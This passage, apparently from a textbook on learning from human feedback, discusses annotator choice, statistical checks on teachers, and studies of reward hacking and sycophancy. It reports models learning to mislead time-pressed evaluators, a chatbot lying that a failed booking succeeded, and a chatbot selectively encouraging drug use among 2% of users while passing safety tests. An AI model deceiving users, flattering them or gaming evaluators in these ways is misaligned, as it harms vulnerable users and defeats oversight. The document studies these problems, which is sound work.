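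Using the median limits the influence of honest minorities as well as of teachers who exaggerate. If seven teachers value gentleness at 0 and three value it at 1, the median is 0, and the robot has no reason to be gentle. The guarantee that the method approaches the best average depends on the median being close to the mean, which isn't true of this group. It also requires that the learner can achieve any combination of features. A robot that met this condition could be both as fast and as gentle as anyone wanted, so the two groups would not conflict. The results are theorems, and do not show how often real annotators misreport.

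### How annotators' backgrounds change a model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of collecting feedback from different groups of people. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating.

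The researchers then trained seven language models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
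| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

All three differences were small but statistically significant, so the choice of annotators did change the models. The scores don't show which group was right, because they depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness. They also don't prove that the groups wanted different behaviour. People who rate most responses as emotionally aware give a model fewer clear contrasts to learn from, which could lower the model's score even if they value emotional awareness as much as the other group does.

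People within each group disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So choosing annotators by gender or politics is an unreliable way to choose a set of values.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than who gave the feedback. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for the majority's rating and 3.9 for using only responses on which all raters agreed. The last figure is hard to interpret because raters disagreed about some 85% of the responses, which left little data. The amount of data doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Averaging the ratings left one label per response, as majority voting did, but it preserved some of what the minority said and reduced toxicity by 22.9 points.

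Other researchers disagree about how much annotators' backgrounds explain their labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes a 2023 study in which adding annotators' demographic details did not improve predictions of their labels, but reports that adding them did help on the same toxic-content data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes another model that demographic details did not improve.

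A model's values also come from sources other than its annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of these values to the text a model learned from before it received any feedback. Ali and colleagues largely avoid confusing the effects of pretraining with those of annotators because each pair of models they compare began from the same starting point. A developer who trains only one model has no such comparison and could wrongly attribute the model's values to its annotators.

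## Checking what the learned behaviour took from its teachers

A developer can't tell from testing and weighting teachers whether the choice of teacher changed what the learner does. Training is partly random, so two learners with the same teacher can end up with quite different scores. To separate the teacher's effect from chance, the developer can train the same kind of learner several times with each teacher, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the learner's random choices. The developer can then compare how much scores vary between teachers with how much they vary between seeds.

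### Teacher or luck

Suppose teachers A, B, C and D each teach five learners, and the four groups' mean scores are 700, 720, 690 and 500. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 60.

Each mean then has a standard error of 60/√5, or about 27, and the difference between two means has a standard error of about 38. A, B and C differ by at most 30 points, which variation between seeds could easily produce. D is 190 points below C, or five standard errors. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, even though comparing four teachers gives six pairs in which a false alarm could occur.

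A, B and C may still differ in quality, since the 95% range for B's advantage over C runs from −50 to 110 points. Detecting a true difference of 30 points four times out of five would take more than 60 learners per teacher, which is feasible with programs but seldom with people.

Human teachers also have to teach each learner separately, because learners behave differently and need different feedback. By the fifth session, a teacher may be more skilled or more tired. Replaying one recorded session to five learners would avoid this, but it would measure only random variation among the learners, not how much the teacher varies from day to day. Comparing kinds of teacher, such as experts and novices, also requires several people of each kind, however many learners each person teaches.

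Averages can also hide differences in stability, such as the more uniform behaviour of the polymath's learners in the table-cleaning task. However, five seeds are too few to estimate stability well, since an observed standard deviation of 60 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 36 to 170.

### Three outside checks

These comparisons need one source of scores for all the learners, because if each teacher marks their own, a lenient teacher will look like a good one. Three further checks reveal different faults.

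| Check | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did not teach | The learner has adapted to its own teachers' habits | A weakness that the new judges share |
| A trusted measure of the task, kept out of training | Approval has risen but performance has not | Anything outside what it measures |
| Situations the teachers rarely saw | The teachers' knowledge had gaps, or the learner extended it wrongly | Errors in familiar situations |

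For example, if a robot's teachers approve 90% of its handovers and new judges approve 60%, it has probably learned something peculiar to its teachers, unless the new judges want a different kind of handover. If both groups approve 90% but a force sensor shows that the robot often squeezes people's fingers, both groups are missing the squeezing. If the sensor readings are good with cups and bad with knives, and the teachers saw only cups, the problem is that the teaching didn't include knives.

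### Evaluators short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used the first two checks together. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

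The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems, some from before training and some from after, without knowing which were which. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one given by people without time limits, and a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

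| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training. The evaluators had not supplied the training feedback, yet they still missed the problem, which showed up only when the outputs were checked against trusted answers. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

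The experiment is weaker evidence about normal training than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to work out the answer, so it could learn only to sound right. When they re-ran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that counting a learner's outputs is a worthwhile check.

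The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. It stayed close to chance with the newer model and the shortened stories, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the information was left out deliberately to imitate evaluators who can't read everything, but the critics point out that the paper doesn't mention this.

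Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, though it is unclear how much this affected the results. The remaining evidence shows that a learner can become more convincing without becoming more correct when neither it nor its teacher has the information to tell whether its answers are right. The time and material teachers get may therefore matter as much as who is chosen.

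### A few users who reward the wrong thing

A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge its outputs. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model that learns from their ratings can treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with language models playing the users.

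They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about harmful urges, such as the urge to use drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges.

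The researchers then changed that second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users when they need correcting.

The problem would barely show in an average across users. If the chatbot misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. A developer has to test the chatbot's behaviour with vulnerable users separately, which is a version of the third check.

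Nobody knows how closely real users would match these simulated ones. There is some evidence that learning from a simulated audience carries over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), participants preferred product descriptions from a model trained on simulated feedback to those from the original model in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This tested persuasion in general, not targeting.

### The GPT-4o update

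In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

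A made-up example shows how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and users' ratings score flattery 2 points above the correction. If the ratings have a weight of 10% and the main reward 90%, the correction wins by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the ratings stay the same but their weight rises to 40%, flattery wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the learner does better by flattering users.

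OpenAI did not establish that the ratings caused the problem. Neither account describes a version of the update trained without the ratings, and comparing the two versions would show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release also show the difference between new judges and independent ones. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but the company measured this partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that the new reward came from. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users over the testers. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

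### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised version of this training, the new probability of a response is proportional to

old probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point above correction. At k = 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, and at k = 3, 83%. If the reward model scores correction higher, the same training reduces agreement.

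Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the error. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. They conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the misconception will prefer answers that confirm it. They did not test this, but a developer could easily vary whether people rate answers to their own questions or to someone else's.

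The choice of raters seems to matter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

| Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
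|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 points | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers for Anthropic | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, for a dataset on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. The groups also saw different conversations and followed different instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the people. A developer would have to show the same pairs to each group to do that.

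In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chatbot. People compared the chatbots without knowing which was which, and each agent then had three days to improve its chatbot using the votes. An unchanged NVIDIA model was included in both rounds of voting so the researchers could compare ratings across rounds.

Eight of the ten chatbots gained on the NVIDIA model, after a correction for answer length and formatting. Benchmark scores hardly moved, and the chatbots that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. One chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Another's score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a safety test. Careless voting probably doesn't explain these results, since voters in the second round passed 161 of 167 attention checks.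 But the agents were free to use other data as well, so the votes may not have caused every change.

### Finding the stage where a fault began

A fault that seems to come from the teachers may have been in the model before they gave any feedback. A developer can check by saving a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, after each stage of training and running the same test on every copy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran this check on three small open models, using three tests of sycophancy. Preference training, which followed training on example answers, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In all nine, the score before preference training was already at least 92% of the score after it. These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' findings, because a reward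 model that favours agreement on some questions and correction on others can push the average either way.

One score can also combine faults with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Models that had only learned to predict text already favoured an answer suggested in the question, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent in these models but appeared in every model with later training. Replacing the people who supply comparisons could at most help with the second fault.

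The same method can trace a single teacher's influence if the developer saves a checkpoint after each batch of feedback and records who gave it. If the robot becomes rough right after D's batch, D's feedback is the likely cause.

To test the suspicion, the developer can train again without D, using several seeds. Because removing D also removes a quarter of the feedback, the fair comparison is with learners trained after a random quarter of everyone's answers is removed. If learners average 690 without D and 590 with the random cut, D's answers were probably making the learners worse. If both average 590, D's answers were about as useful as anyone else's.

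### Why removing a teacher may not undo the harm

Suppose D answers the first 200 of 1,000 comparisons and always prefers the faster clip. After those 200, the robot makes only fast movements, so the other teachers compare only fast movements in the remaining 800. Deleting D's answers leaves 800 honest ones, but none of them shows whether a slow movement would have been better. The refitted reward model has to extrapolate to slow movements, and a robot that continues from its current policy may never try one again.

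Any trust weights the learner estimated while D was shaping the reward will also favour colleagues who agreed with D, so the developer should re-estimate them from scratch.

The options after a bad result therefore suit different cases:

- **Retraining without the teacher** works best from a checkpoint that predates the teacher's first answer, with new questions about what the learner does from then on. This is the most thorough repair for one teacher's influence, and the most expensive with people. It can also leave a gap if that teacher was the only one who knew part of the task.
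- **Reweighting** costs much less and keeps whatever the teacher got right. It can work if other teachers judged the same range of behaviour, but it can't supply comparisons that nobody made.
- **Collecting new feedback** is necessary when all the teachers share the fault. The new questions should put the bad behaviour next to a good alternative, which may have to come from an old checkpoint or a demonstration. If the teachers erred because they lacked time or information, asking them again under the same conditions will reproduce the error.

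Developers have also tried to correct the reward model directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove five reward models' internal signal for agreeing with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the share of correct judgements that the model abandoned fell from 36.5% to 16.0% in one case but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% in another.

Williams and colleagues found their own repairs similarly unreliable. Adding safety data throughout training, even when it made up 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, which a test for the original lie alone would have missed.

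OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. Restoring an earlier version avoids having to remove an influence afterwards, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since.
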